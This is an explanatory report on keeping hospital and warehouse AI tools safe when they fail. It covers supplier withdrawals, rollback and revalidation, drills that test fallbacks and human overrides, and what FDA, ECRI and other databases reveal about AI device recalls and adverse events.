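A withdrawal usually comes with some notice, but the hospital may hear late because the notice goes to its supplier first. The Council's April guide describes unplanned withdrawals as more common with AI than with traditional software. Its example is OpenAI retiring models that other companies' products rely on, but it gives no figures for how often this happens or what it costs customers.

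The best-documented government order in logistics kept Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan off the road for about three months. Baidu ran its own cars, so it was not a customer losing a hosted model. But a similar order could leave a hospital or warehouse without a model even though its own system had no fault, and without knowing when the order would end.

Contracts are weakest in these sudden cases. The April guide's sample wording gives a departing customer its data within 30 days and up to 40 hours of help with the move. But a bankrupt company may have nobody left to provide that help, and an order might forbid a company from helping. Customers should therefore export their data, settings and logs regularly while everything is working.

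The local test set should also include the old model's outputs. The Council recommends comparing a replacement's outputs with the old model's, which is impossible if the old model is no longer available and nobody saved its outputs.

#### Is a second provider worth the work?

Validating a second model takes more work than signing a contract for it. Suppose a replacement sepsis model also finds 34 of the 40 sepsis cases in the test set. Its true detection rate could be from about 71% to 93%. The hospital would need around 200 sepsis cases to narrow that range to about five points either way. If a clinician takes 15 minutes to confirm each case from the chart, the review would take 50 hours, not counting work on false alarms, connections or training.

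For the note-taker, a hospital can decide whether to keep a second provider ready by comparing the time this would save with the time it would take. In an invented example, the tool saves clinicians 40 hours a day. If the provider stopped supplying it, the hospital would need 60 working days to choose, connect and validate another, but only five if it had one ready. Having the second provider ready would therefore avoid 55 working days without the tool, saving clinicians 2,200 hours. Keeping it ready would take 200 hours a year, including repeat checks after updates.

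200 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 9%

On these figures, the second provider is worthwhile if the chance of losing the first is more than about 9% a year, or once in 11 years. Subscription fees would raise that threshold. A hospital with only one or two such tools might accept the risk and let clinicians type. A large group could spread the cost of validation over many sites.

The same calculation isn't enough for a sepsis alert, because the loss falls on patients. The decision depends mainly on whether nurses could keep up the extra observations for two or three months. If they couldn't, the hospital has a much stronger case for a second model.

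The Council recommends diversifying where clinically and operationally feasible, and planning for several AI systems to fail together. A second product built on the same language model wouldn't help. A cheaper compromise is to choose a substitute in advance and run it on the stored test set once a year, without connecting it to live records. The hospital would still have to set up the substitute in an emergency, but it would already know whether it was worth connecting.

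### Containing the fault and rolling back

Recovering from wrong outputs takes longer than recovering from an outage, because staff also have to find and correct the effects. Suppose the note-taker receives a faulty update at 8 am on a Monday and starts putting wrong drugs or doses in 2% of its notes. It writes up 60 consultations an hour over a ten-hour day. By the time a pharmacist notices the problem at noon on Tuesday, the tool has written 840 notes.

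Staff first contain the fault by turning the tool off, and clinicians type their notes instead. Before anyone repairs the tool, engineers should save its settings, prompts and logs, as well as the model if the hospital holds it, because a repair can overwrite the evidence. The Council also recommends changing the tool's login keys if someone may have tampered with it, and checking other AI systems that share its components. For example, discharge letters written by the same language model may have the same errors.

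The supplier then rolls the tool back to its pre-update version. The prompts, settings and connections have to go back with it, unless one of them has changed for a good reason. For example, if the hospital's laboratory switched units on Sunday, restoring Friday's connection would replace the old error with a new one.

### Why revalidation lengthens the RTO

NIST recommends checking after a repair that the data are complete and current and that all the functions work. Those checks are usually enough for an ordinary program, but an AI model can pass both and still give bad answers, so its accuracy needs to be checked too.

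The Council's April guide allows a shortened revalidation after a rollback, because the hospital has already validated the earlier version. The hospital must still revalidate it in the current environment, since patients and equipment may have changed. The Council's June guide calls for two tests after an incident, one that repeats the original benchmarks and one that uses data representative of the incident period.

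For the hypothetical sepsis alert, the time needed depends on what the engineers had to change. Each total includes 30 minutes to notice the fault and decide what to do.

| Route back | Repair | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, for comparison | 90 minutes | 15 minutes on its functions | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Restart the same model | 90 minutes | 60 minutes on stored cases | 3 hours |
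| Roll back to an earlier model | 60 minutes | 60 minutes on stored cases, 2 hours on recent charts | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Replace with another model | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | About 8 weeks |

The two-hour estimate for checking recent charts assumes that two clinicians split 60 charts and spend four minutes on each. The rollback itself is quicker than the restart, but the whole process takes an hour and a half longer and exceeds the four-hour limit. Skipping the charts would bring it back within the limit, but the hospital would rely on a model that nobody had checked on its current patients. It is better to meet the RTO by using the nurses' observations and give the clinicians time to finish the charts.

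According to NIST, the maximum tolerable downtime must also cover any time staff spend reprocessing data after the system is back. If a sepsis alert restarts after three hours but takes another 90 minutes to work through the missed laboratory results, it has been out of use for four and a half hours.

### Reconciling records and reviewing decisions

Before staff put the AI back into use, they have to update its data with what happened while it was down. If nurses wrote observations on paper, someone must enter them with the time each measurement was taken. A blood pressure taken at 2 am but entered as 8 am could make a patient who has since got worse look stable.

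Recovery can also create duplicate notes. If clinicians kept recording consultations while the note-taker was down, the supplier may process the recordings later and add a second note to a visit that already has a typed one. The two notes may give different doses. A simple rule is to keep the clinician's signed note as the record and hold late drafts in a separate queue until the clinician accepts or deletes them.

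The review of past decisions shouldn't wait for the repair, because patients may be taking the wrong medicine in the meantime. Of the 840 notes in the example, about 17 contained a wrong drug or dose. If clinicians caught three-quarters of these errors when they signed the notes, about four are still in the records. Finding them by checking all 840 notes at two minutes each would take 28 hours. If only 300 notes mention a drug, staff can check only those in ten hours, starting with the drugs for which a wrong dose is most dangerous.

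Missed alerts are harder to review than wrong notes because they leave nothing on the chart to check. The hospital has to run the repaired sepsis model on the stored data from the whole period and list every patient whose score should have set off an alert. Doctors can then examine those still in hospital and contact those who have gone home. If the hospital did not log the model's inputs, it would have to reconstruct them from patients' records.

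The Council's June guide requires this clinical review before the AI goes back into use. That is sensible for a tool that can harm patients, though it could delay the return by days if the fault went unnoticed for months. A hospital could reasonably restart a revalidated tool before the review is finished if the review has its own staff and other patients are at risk without the tool.

### Returning in stages

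NIST describes running a recovered system alongside its substitute until staff are confident that the recovered system works, though US government rules don't require every system to be able to do this. For an AI tool, running both means the model produces scores in the background while nurses keep using the fallback.

The hypothetical sepsis alert normally fires 20 times a day across four wards. If the hospital switched it back on for one ward first, staff would see only about five alerts a day, enough to reveal only a gross fault. Running it in the background on all four wards would give them 20 a day to compare with the nurses' own findings. The hospital could then turn on the live alerts ward by ward, mainly to check that they reach the right phones.

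The extra nurses should stay until the last ward is live, because the hospital may need the fallback again at short notice. The duty manager then tells every ward that the alert is back, and the sepsis consultant signs the log. The technical team saves a new copy of the restored model, settings and connections, so the next rollback starts from a version the hospital has checked.

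## Testing the fallback and the override

In the last test of the hypothetical sepsis alert, one ward had run out of score sheets. The plan only named the sheets as the fallback, so nobody could have learned of the shortage by reading it. To find such faults, an organisation needs several kinds of test, from an hour's discussion in a meeting room to turning the AI off while staff are relying on it.

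*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006; NIST SP 800-84) distinguishes exercises from tests. An exercise simulates an emergency to check the plan and the people, while a test measures whether the actual systems work, in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. Grance and colleagues suggest training staff first, then holding exercises, and running tests last, so that an organization can find the obvious gaps cheaply before anyone touches a live system.

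### Six tests in rising order of realism

| Test | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Main risk | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist review | Missing forms, old phone numbers, lapsed training | Whether the fallback works | False confidence | End the review |
| Tabletop exercise | Disputes over who decides, steps that nobody owns | How long each step takes | Someone mistakes the story for a real outage | Announce the end; stop at once for a real emergency |
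| Restore test | Missing files, expired login keys, slow repairs | Whether staff can manage in the meantime | Engineers overwrite the live system | Disconnect the test copy |
| Override drill | Whether the person on duty can stop the tool | Whether that person would have noticed a fault | The tool stays off, or stops on too many wards | Turn the outputs back on and check each ward |
| Simulation with wrong outputs | Whether staff question a faulty tool | How often they would do so on an ordinary shift | A false result reaches a real record | Tell the participants and delete the false data |
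| Live switch-off test | Real speed, workload and hidden dependencies | Rare errors | Late treatment or late orders | Turn the AI back on |

A **checklist review** is more useful if the reviewer goes to the ward and counts the supplies. For example, ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide to record-system outages, recommends that every patient care area keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours, and a manager answering from memory will probably say the ward has enough even if it doesn't.

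In a **tabletop exercise**, a facilitator describes an incident and then adds complications. One example from Grance and colleagues is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. For the sepsis alert, the messages might be:

- 02:00: A nurse mentions that her ward has had no alerts since the evening.
- 02:20: The supplier says that its servers are working normally.
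- 02:40: The duty manager is dealing with a fire alarm and doesn't answer the phone.
- 03:30: A patient whom the tool scored as low risk turns out to have sepsis.
- 07:00: The day shift arrives, and the supplier offers to install last month's model at once.

After each message, the facilitator asks who would act and on whose authority. The scenario should include prolonged outages and partial failures, which ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* recommends rehearsing instead of idealised recoveries. It should also be plausible. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, cite 39 IT failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years. Of these, 44% affected several hospital sites at once, and about 85% began with internal network or software errors, which a hospital would miss if it rehearsed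 only ransomware.

A **restore test** rebuilds the AI tool from its saved model, prompts and settings on a separate computer, then runs the stored test cases on it. If the supplier hosts the model, the customer can ask the supplier to demonstrate a rollback instead. Grance and colleagues suggest combining tests with routine work, such as moving a server or installing an update, which is cheaper and less disruptive than a separate event.

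In an **override drill**, an observer hands the charge nurse a card at 3 am saying that the tool's scores are wrong, and starts a stopwatch. The nurse has to find the control, log in, pause the tool on her ward and confirm that the scores have gone. The drill tests whether she has the authority and access to pause the tool, but not whether she would have noticed the fault without the card.

### Whether staff notice wrong outputs

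Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, tested directly whether nurses would notice an attack, using patient monitors rather than AI. Twenty nurses each looked after three patients, played by actors, in a German hospital's training ward. The nurses thought the study was about improving workflow. About a minute and a half apart, the three patients' monitors began to show dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients said they felt well. Then all six monitors on the ward did the same.

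No nurse rejected the readings while the false alarms came one at a time. After all six monitors went off, 12 of the 20 nurses rejected them. Of the other eight, four stopped treatment out of uncertainty or frustration, and four continued treatment that would have harmed real patients. With so few nurses, the true share who would reject the readings could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. It may be lower on a real ward, because a colleague who was in on the experiment gave the nurses hints in the last phase.

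The nurses who caught the fault talked more with the patients, spent longer at the central screen and made more use of equipment that wasn't networked. Willing and colleagues compared the nurses after grouping them by whether they caught the fault, so these habits may not be why they caught it. The habits are still sensible to practise.

The false readings in this experiment were unusually easy to doubt because they showed six patients collapsing at once while the patients looked fine. When a sepsis alert misses one patient, nurses have no false reading to question. A hospital's simulation should therefore include a missing alert and a single plausible error as well as a dramatic failure.

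Testers should introduce wrong outputs only in a training copy of the system that has invented patients and no connection to live records, with one safe exception. The hypothetical hospital runs an invented test patient through its live model, and engineers can make that patient's score wrong without changing anyone else's. This tests whether the monitor raises the alarm and whether somebody responds. Participants in a simulation also need a debriefing, because learning they would have harmed a patient can be distressing. Willing and colleagues had psychological support available, though nobody used it.

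### Turning the AI off safely

To test how staff manage without alerts, a hospital can hide them from the ward while the model keeps running. It can also disconnect the model completely, which also shows whether anything else depends on it. Hiding the alerts is safer because a clinician who isn't caring for the patients can watch the hidden scores. If the model flags a patient and the nurses haven't identified that patient within 30 minutes, the clinician tells them.

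A single test will rarely include such a patient. The hypothetical alert catches two patients a day, across four wards, whom nurses would otherwise find hours later. On one ward during one eight-hour shift, the expected number is:

2 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/6

The hospital would have to run about six of these tests to include one such patient. A live test therefore measures speed and workload well, but the hospital needs stored charts to find out how many patients the nurses would miss.

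Grance and colleagues recommend that the test director and every member of the test team have the power to end a test immediately. The plan the observers carry should include the steps for ending it and emergency phone numbers. The ward test might be stopped for a real emergency, a hidden alert that nurses have missed for 30 minutes, or the loss of the extra nurse. Before the test begins, engineers should turn the alerts off and on again once, because ending the test won't protect patients if restoring the alerts takes an hour.

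The timing of a test affects both its safety and its realism. Grance and colleagues warn against testing at peak times, but also note that fewer staff are available during holidays. Jo and colleagues studied a night-time shutdown at Severance Hospital in Seoul. The timing suited a server replacement, but the shutdown revealed little about how the hospital would cope on a Monday morning. A hospital can test on a quiet shift first, then on a busier one if that goes well.

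How much a test disrupts a warehouse depends on the test's size. The hypothetical warehouse described earlier has 20 workers, who each pick 150 items an hour with robots or 50 from a printed list. Suppose customers order 2,700 items an hour.

| Workers using printed lists for two hours | Capacity per hour | Backlog at the end | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | None | – |
| 4 | 2,600 | 200 | 40 minutes |
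| 20 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 11 hours 20 minutes |

Four workers are enough to show whether people can read the labels and reach the shelves. Managers can then calculate most of what they would have learned from a full switch-off, but not whether 20 workers would get in each other's way.

### Tests before launch

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's April guide recommends that hospitals test a non-production copy of an AI tool before the tool goes live. Staff would try unusual cases and failure modes, feed in incomplete data, and check that rollback, human override and the fail-safe all work. They would also test for over-reliance by checking that the workflow makes a person verify critical decisions. The guide also recommends a tabletop exercise on AI incidents before launch, and later exercises that include the supplier.

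The weeks before launch are also the easiest time to measure how well the fallback works, because staff are still doing the job without the tool. Suppose nurses take a median of three hours to spot a deteriorating patient before the sepsis alert is introduced, and five hours when it is switched off for a test two years later. The hospital then knows that the fallback has got worse, perhaps because nurses have lost skill or because there are fewer of them. Without the first measurement, it couldn't tell whether five hours was normal.

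### What to record

A test should produce measurements as well as a pass or fail. The table gives invented results for a night test of the sepsis alert, in which engineers deliberately gave the test patient a wrong score. Each of the 12 nurses on duty also scored five stored charts using only the printed sheet.

| Measure | How to record it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | First wrong score to the call to the duty manager | 60 minutes | 35 minutes |
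| Time to decide | Call to the order to start the fallback | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time to switch | Order to the first extra observations on the last ward | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Staff who could do the task | Nurses who scored all five charts correctly | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Error rate | Wrong scores among the 60 charts | 5% | 10% |
| Backlog | Overdue observations when the test ended | 5 | 8 |
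| Time to return | Decision to restart to the last ward going live | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |

The three times add up to 100 minutes, so the hospital missed its 90-minute objective even though it noticed the fault early. Switching faster would help more than better monitoring. The switching time has to be measured until the last ward has switched, because an average over four wards could hide one where nobody had started.

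The charts also suggest that the three nurses who made all six errors need practice. If six different nurses had made one error each, the sheet would be the more likely cause.

### How often to test

A fault in a fallback usually stays hidden until somebody tries to use it. Suppose such faults arise at a rate of λ a year and staff test the fallback every τ years. A fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests, so the fallback stays broken for about half the interval. The share of time for which it is broken is roughly:

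λτ ÷ 2

This slightly overstates the problem, because it counts a second fault in a fallback that is already broken. The exact formula is:

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ λτ

With one hidden fault every two years, λ is 0.5.

| Test interval | Approximate share of time broken | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25% | 21% |
| Every six months | 12.5% | 12% |
| Quarterly | 6% | 6% |
| Monthly | 2% | 2% |

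With yearly tests, the fallback would be useless in about one outage in five. Testing quarterly instead takes three more tests a year and gains 56 days of working fallback, or about 19 days per extra test. Going from quarterly to monthly takes eight more tests and gains only 14 days, or less than two days per extra test.

These figures assume that faults arise at random and at a steady rate, that only a test reveals them, that every test finds every fault, and that staff repair faults immediately. The last two assumptions are the most doubtful. If repairs take a month, quarterly testing leaves the fallback broken about 10% of the time instead of 6%. If quarterly tests can find only four in five faults and a yearly live test finds the rest, the fallback is broken about 9% of the time.

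A hospital should replace the assumed fault rate with its own as soon as it can. If quarterly tests reveal four separate faults in two years, λ is about 2 a year, and the fallback has been broken about 21% of the time. The hospital would have to test about every three weeks to reduce that to 6%.

Quick checks of individual parts can be frequent, even though nobody can run a full switch-off every three weeks. For record systems, ONC recommends weekly tests of the read-only copy, monthly tests of the generator and a full restore from backup, quarterly tests of the standby site, and at least one unannounced downtime drill a year. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a Saudi pilot study, suggests holding drills about twice a year.

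Some events call for a test outside the regular schedule. Grance and colleagues mention changes to the organisation or the plan, and high staff turnover. For AI, a major model update or moving a fallback form into a new computer system should also prompt a test.

### What a run of passes proves

If a hospital runs 12 drills and every one succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A fallback that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 12 drills by luck:

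(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

After 12 successful drills, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 22%. One failure in the 12 would raise that limit to 34%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need 59 successful drills in a row, which would take almost five years at one a month. By then many of the staff, and probably the model, would have changed.

Recording how long each switch takes gives more information than recording only whether it passed. Suppose the 12 switches took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and the times follow a bell curve. The hospital could then be 95% confident that at least 95% of switches would take less than 52 minutes. If its limit is an hour, this is much better evidence than 12 passes that switches will finish in time.

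Both calculations are valid only if the drills resemble real failures. Twelve successes on weekday afternoons with the same charge nurse are almost no evidence of how staff would handle a failure on a Sunday night.

### Evidence that drills help

*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest improvement. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two exercises, at least four months apart, between 2018 and 2020. The first simulated a road accident and the second a terrorist attack, each with about 50 casualties. Only the chief pharmacists knew about each exercise before the morning it took place. Four assessors checked whether staff took the expected actions and how well they performed them.

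| Measure | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions completed | 69% | 84% |
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Time to gather the crisis team | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 23-minute figure excludes one pharmacy that never formed a team in the first exercise, so the real improvement in speed was larger. The exercises also prompted the three pharmacies without a disaster plan to write one. The fourth already had a plan and assembled its team in five minutes the first time, but it completed only 71% of the expected actions, about the same as the others. Having a plan seems to have helped staff start quickly but not to have helped them much after that.

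The study by Schumacher and colleagues had no comparison group, and the chief pharmacists helped to score their own departments. It did not measure performance in a real emergency, so staff may have become better at exercises rather than at handling disasters. Neither scenario involved a computer failure.

In July 2024, Bae and colleagues rehearsed a computer failure with 60 staff at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. The staff used a virtual copy of the hospital to take seven fictional outpatients from registration to payment without the main record and ordering systems. They completed all seven cases, in 25 to 47 minutes each. The five facilitators scored the readiness of the virtual hospital at 70% and of the emergency prescribing program at 90%.

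The exercise was useful for finding faults, including problems with user permissions and with how the program classified prescriptions. It is weaker evidence that the hospital could cope, because everyone sat in one computer room, the scenario assumed that the network and internal messages still worked, and there was only one session. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%.

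Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024) built a more demanding test, described in *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*. An intensive care doctor had to treat four simulated patients, one of them bleeding internally, without records, laboratory results, imaging systems or normal communications. The doctor managed all four, but was the only participant and had already worked through a real ransomware attack. Marsh-Armstrong and colleagues say more research is needed on whether such training improves the response to a real attack.

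*Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and concludes that exercises are an excellent way to improve planning but need more rigorous evaluation. *Risk Mitigation Measures Captured by a Tertiary Hospital's Disaster Simulation* notes that simulations also let observers watch staff improvise as problems arise, which studies written after a real disaster often fail to capture.

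None of these studies shows that drills led to better performance in a real outage. Jo and colleagues' study of the planned shutdown in Seoul came closest, but it had no untrained group for comparison. The intensive care unit at King's College Hospital had tested its plan and still switched to paper late.

The studies also tested the loss of records, monitors or ordinary hospital capacity, and none rehearsed the failure of an AI tool. The argument for AI drills is therefore based on studies of these other failures and on guidance from the Health Sector Coordinating Council. The argument is reasonable, because drills do uncover missing forms and unclear roles. A hospital that runs an AI drill would add useful evidence by publishing the times and errors it recorded, including poor results.

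### A one-year calendar

The critical tool in this example is the AI that adjusts oxygen on ventilators. Its fallback is to hold the oxygen at a preset level until a nurse arrives. The medium-impact tool is the ambient note-taker, and its fallback is typing the notes. A test lung is a device that stands in for the patient.

| When | Oxygen control (critical) | Note-taker (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Unplug the sensor on a ventilator connected to a test lung; check the preset and the alarm | – |
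| Every quarter | Override drill on a different shift, unannounced to ward staff | Open the short template and type one note |
| January | Checklist review | Checklist review |
| February | Tabletop: a network fault affects every ventilator at night | – |
| April | Restore test with the maker | Rollback test with the supplier |
| May | Simulation: the sensor reads falsely high | – |
| June | Live switch-off for two stable patients, by day, with a nurse at each bedside | Tabletop: the supplier closes without notice |
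| September | Repeat the simulation with staff who missed the first | Simulation: clinicians check ten invented notes, three with wrong doses |
| November | Live switch-off at night, with the same safeguards | Live switch-off in one clinic for a morning |
| December | Compare the year's results and set new dates | The same |

The monthly check takes a few minutes and covers the part of the oxygen fallback that has to work before anyone arrives. The note-taker needs far less testing, because clinicians will notice an outage and can type. If the clinic sees 40 patients during the November test and each note takes four extra minutes, the test will take only 2 hours 40 minutes of clinicians' time in total.

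After each test, Grance and colleagues recommend an immediate debriefing, followed by a written report with recommendations. They would report a serious safety problem to management at once instead of waiting for the report. Each fault then needs an owner, a repair date and a retest, since the interval calculation depends on the repair. ONC also recommends a log of all downtime tests, which makes it easier to spot tests that were only for show. The usual signs are:

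- The same experienced people took part every time, always on a weekday.
- Someone restocked the forms that morning.
- The test ended when the AI went off, before anyone had used the fallback.
- The report has no times or error counts.
- The person who wrote the scenario also took part in the response.
- Every test passed, or the same fault appears in two reports running.

A manager can check the last sign in a few minutes by choosing one fault from the previous report and going to see whether anybody has fixed it. At the hypothetical hospital, the manager would open the drawer on the ward that ran out of score sheets.

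## Where failures of safeguards are recorded

The main public databases record what went wrong with a product but rarely how staff managed without it, so a hospital can't simply look up how often fallbacks fail elsewhere.

| Where to look | What it holds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports (MAUDE) | Suspected deaths, injuries and malfunctions | No figures on how often each device is used |
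| FDA recall database | Recalls since November 2002, with causes and remedies | Faults that makers fix through ordinary updates |
| US patient safety organisations | Confidential reports from healthcare providers | The public sees only summaries |
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Problems with devices and, since August 2026, with any AI used in care | Voluntary, and new to AI |
| NHS incident reporting | Incidents that staff in England record | Staff have to know that AI was involved |
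| AI Incident Database | Incidents in all industries, mostly from news reports | Outages that never reach the news |
| Accident investigations | Detailed timelines and causes | Few events, and slow to appear |
| Company accounts | Outage times and technical causes | The company chooses what to disclose |

### Who has to report a device failure

In the United States, makers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain device failures to the FDA, and anyone else may do so. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), and planned to replace MAUDE with it in May. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the change makes reports easier to search but doesn't alter what companies must submit.

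A device maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries, but it can choose whether to report a malfunction. So if an AI device fails and nurses take over before anyone is hurt, the hospital has no duty to tell the FDA.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, it warns against using them to calculate failure rates or compare devices.

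### Recalls of AI devices

In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks FDA rules, so a recalled device may stay in use after a software fix. Three studies have counted recalls of devices on the FDA's list of AI products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) grouped recalls by the type of failure. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) grouped them by the root cause in the FDA's records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared recalls with MAUDE reports and with makers' safety notices from 18 European countries, including the UK.

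| Study | AI devices | Recalled devices | Recalls | Most common causes or problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls); delay or loss of function (44) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | – | 162 | Software design (68 recalls); still under investigation (37); device design (13) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | – | Usage (12 devices); software (11); output (10) |

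The 44 recalls for delay or loss of function matter most for continuity planning, because staff would have needed a fallback in those cases. They covered about 756,000 units, or 17,000 per recall, twice the average for diagnostic errors. Lee and colleagues also found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, so a hospital should have its fallback ready on the first day of use. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

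The studies seem to disagree about human error, partly because they measured different things. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with how people used the devices triggered recalls most often, while Chen and colleagues attribute only 2 of 162 recalls to use error. Ren's team counted a recalled device under "usage" if any report or safety notice about it mentioned a usage problem, whether or not that problem led to the recall. Chen's team relied on root causes that came mainly from the makers' own investigations. Usage also leads software by only one device in Ren's figures.

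Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching MAUDE report or European safety notice. A hospital that checked only those sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

A lack of evidence before launch may be a better warning sign. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren's team found a weaker link, and its margin of error includes no effect.

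### Reports of adverse events

Counts of adverse event reports depend heavily on the period and devices covered. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* linked 489 events to 36 of 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and many of the others may have been unrelated to AI.

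*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but its counts by product type allow at most 82% for any four devices. Two reports recorded a death, and in both the family or the maker said the device wasn't to blame.

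None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Without a date and a time, nobody can work out how long staff took to notice a failure or switch to a fallback.

### How many reports concern a failed fallback?

None of these studies counts failed fallbacks or overrides, so the number is unknown. The nearest category is "protective measures" in the international coding system that Ren's team used. It applied to 6 of the 903 devices, and 2 of those 6 had been recalled. The category is broad, and the figures don't show whether a fail-safe failed after the AI did.

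A few individual reports come closer to recording a failed safeguard. Babic and colleagues describe two in which a remote patient-monitoring system failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The alerts were the system's main function, though, and it is unclear from the reports whether anyone had a backup for them. Other MAUDE reports involve manual control. In one, an X-ray exposure continued until staff interrupted it by hand. In another, a manual override in radiotherapy planning software caused a patient to receive 10% too much radiation because it made the program treat the patient's body as water.

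Researchers could look for more cases by reading the reports' free text, as Larsen and colleagues did for record-system downtime. A similar search for AI would need terms such as "switched off", "reverted to manual" and "override", because the standard codes don't separate these events.

### Why the records give a distorted picture

Staff rarely file a report when a fallback works. Suppose AI tools stop 1,000 times in a year and the fallback fails 50 times. If staff report half of the failures and one in 50 of the successes, the database will contain 25 failed fallbacks and 19 that worked. A reader would conclude that fallbacks fail 57% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

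Silent failures distort the records in the opposite direction, because nobody can report a fault they haven't noticed. Some faults are visible only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease when only 30 have it. Each prediction looks reasonable on its own. They also point out that doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it instead of reporting it.

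Staff may also notice a problem but not report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists three common reasons: they don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon. ECRI also cites complicated reporting systems and fear of blame, according to TechTarget.

Mandatory device reporting leaves out tools that aren't medical devices, including most note-takers, staffing tools and warehouse systems. Even regulated software can have very few reports. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* found only two MAUDE reports about prescription treatment apps by April 2025. That could mean the apps are safe, few people use them, or few people report problems.

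Suppliers control much of the remaining information. The FDA removes trade secrets from reports before publishing them. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its device had missed only one such event and that some of the other reports involved the display of data, but it declined to explain each case fully. Its account may be right, but outsiders can't check it. A hospital's contract should allow it to report faults to regulators and safety organisations and to warn other customers.

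Even a large rise in reports can be hard to interpret. The FDA received eight reports about a sinus-surgery navigation system before its maker added AI in 2021 and at least 100 afterwards, according to the Reuters investigation. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a link. Without knowing how many operations used the system in each period, nobody can tell whether it became more dangerous.

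### ECRI's AI reports and its "digital darkness" ranking

ECRI has collected reports of device problems since 1972. In August 2026 it opened its free, confidential reporting network to suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider danger, ECRI warns makers, hospitals and regulators. The network accepts reports about note-takers and chatbots that would never appear in MAUDE. Hospitals can also send reports to patient safety organisations. ECRI runs one that has gathered more than 8 million reports of all kinds.

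ECRI announced the change with a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 9%, or 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was too small and selective to give a national rate, and it counted people rather than errors. The size of the unsure group is still informative, because people in these roles would normally investigate such errors.

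ECRI also publishes an annual list of health technology hazards. For 2026 it ranked "unpreparedness for a 'digital darkness' event" second, behind the misuse of AI chatbots. Digital darkness means a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, whether from a cyberattack, a natural disaster, a supplier's outage or an internal fault.

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) explains how the organisation chooses the hazards. ECRI staff nominate topics based on investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research, conversations with people in the field and the thousands of problem reports ECRI receives. Specialists from across ECRI and outside advisers then select the top ten, weighing how severe, frequent and widespread each hazard is, how hard it is to recognise, how much publicity it may attract and whether hospitals can prevent it. Every hazard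 on the list must be at least partly preventable, but any one of the other factors can be enough to include it.

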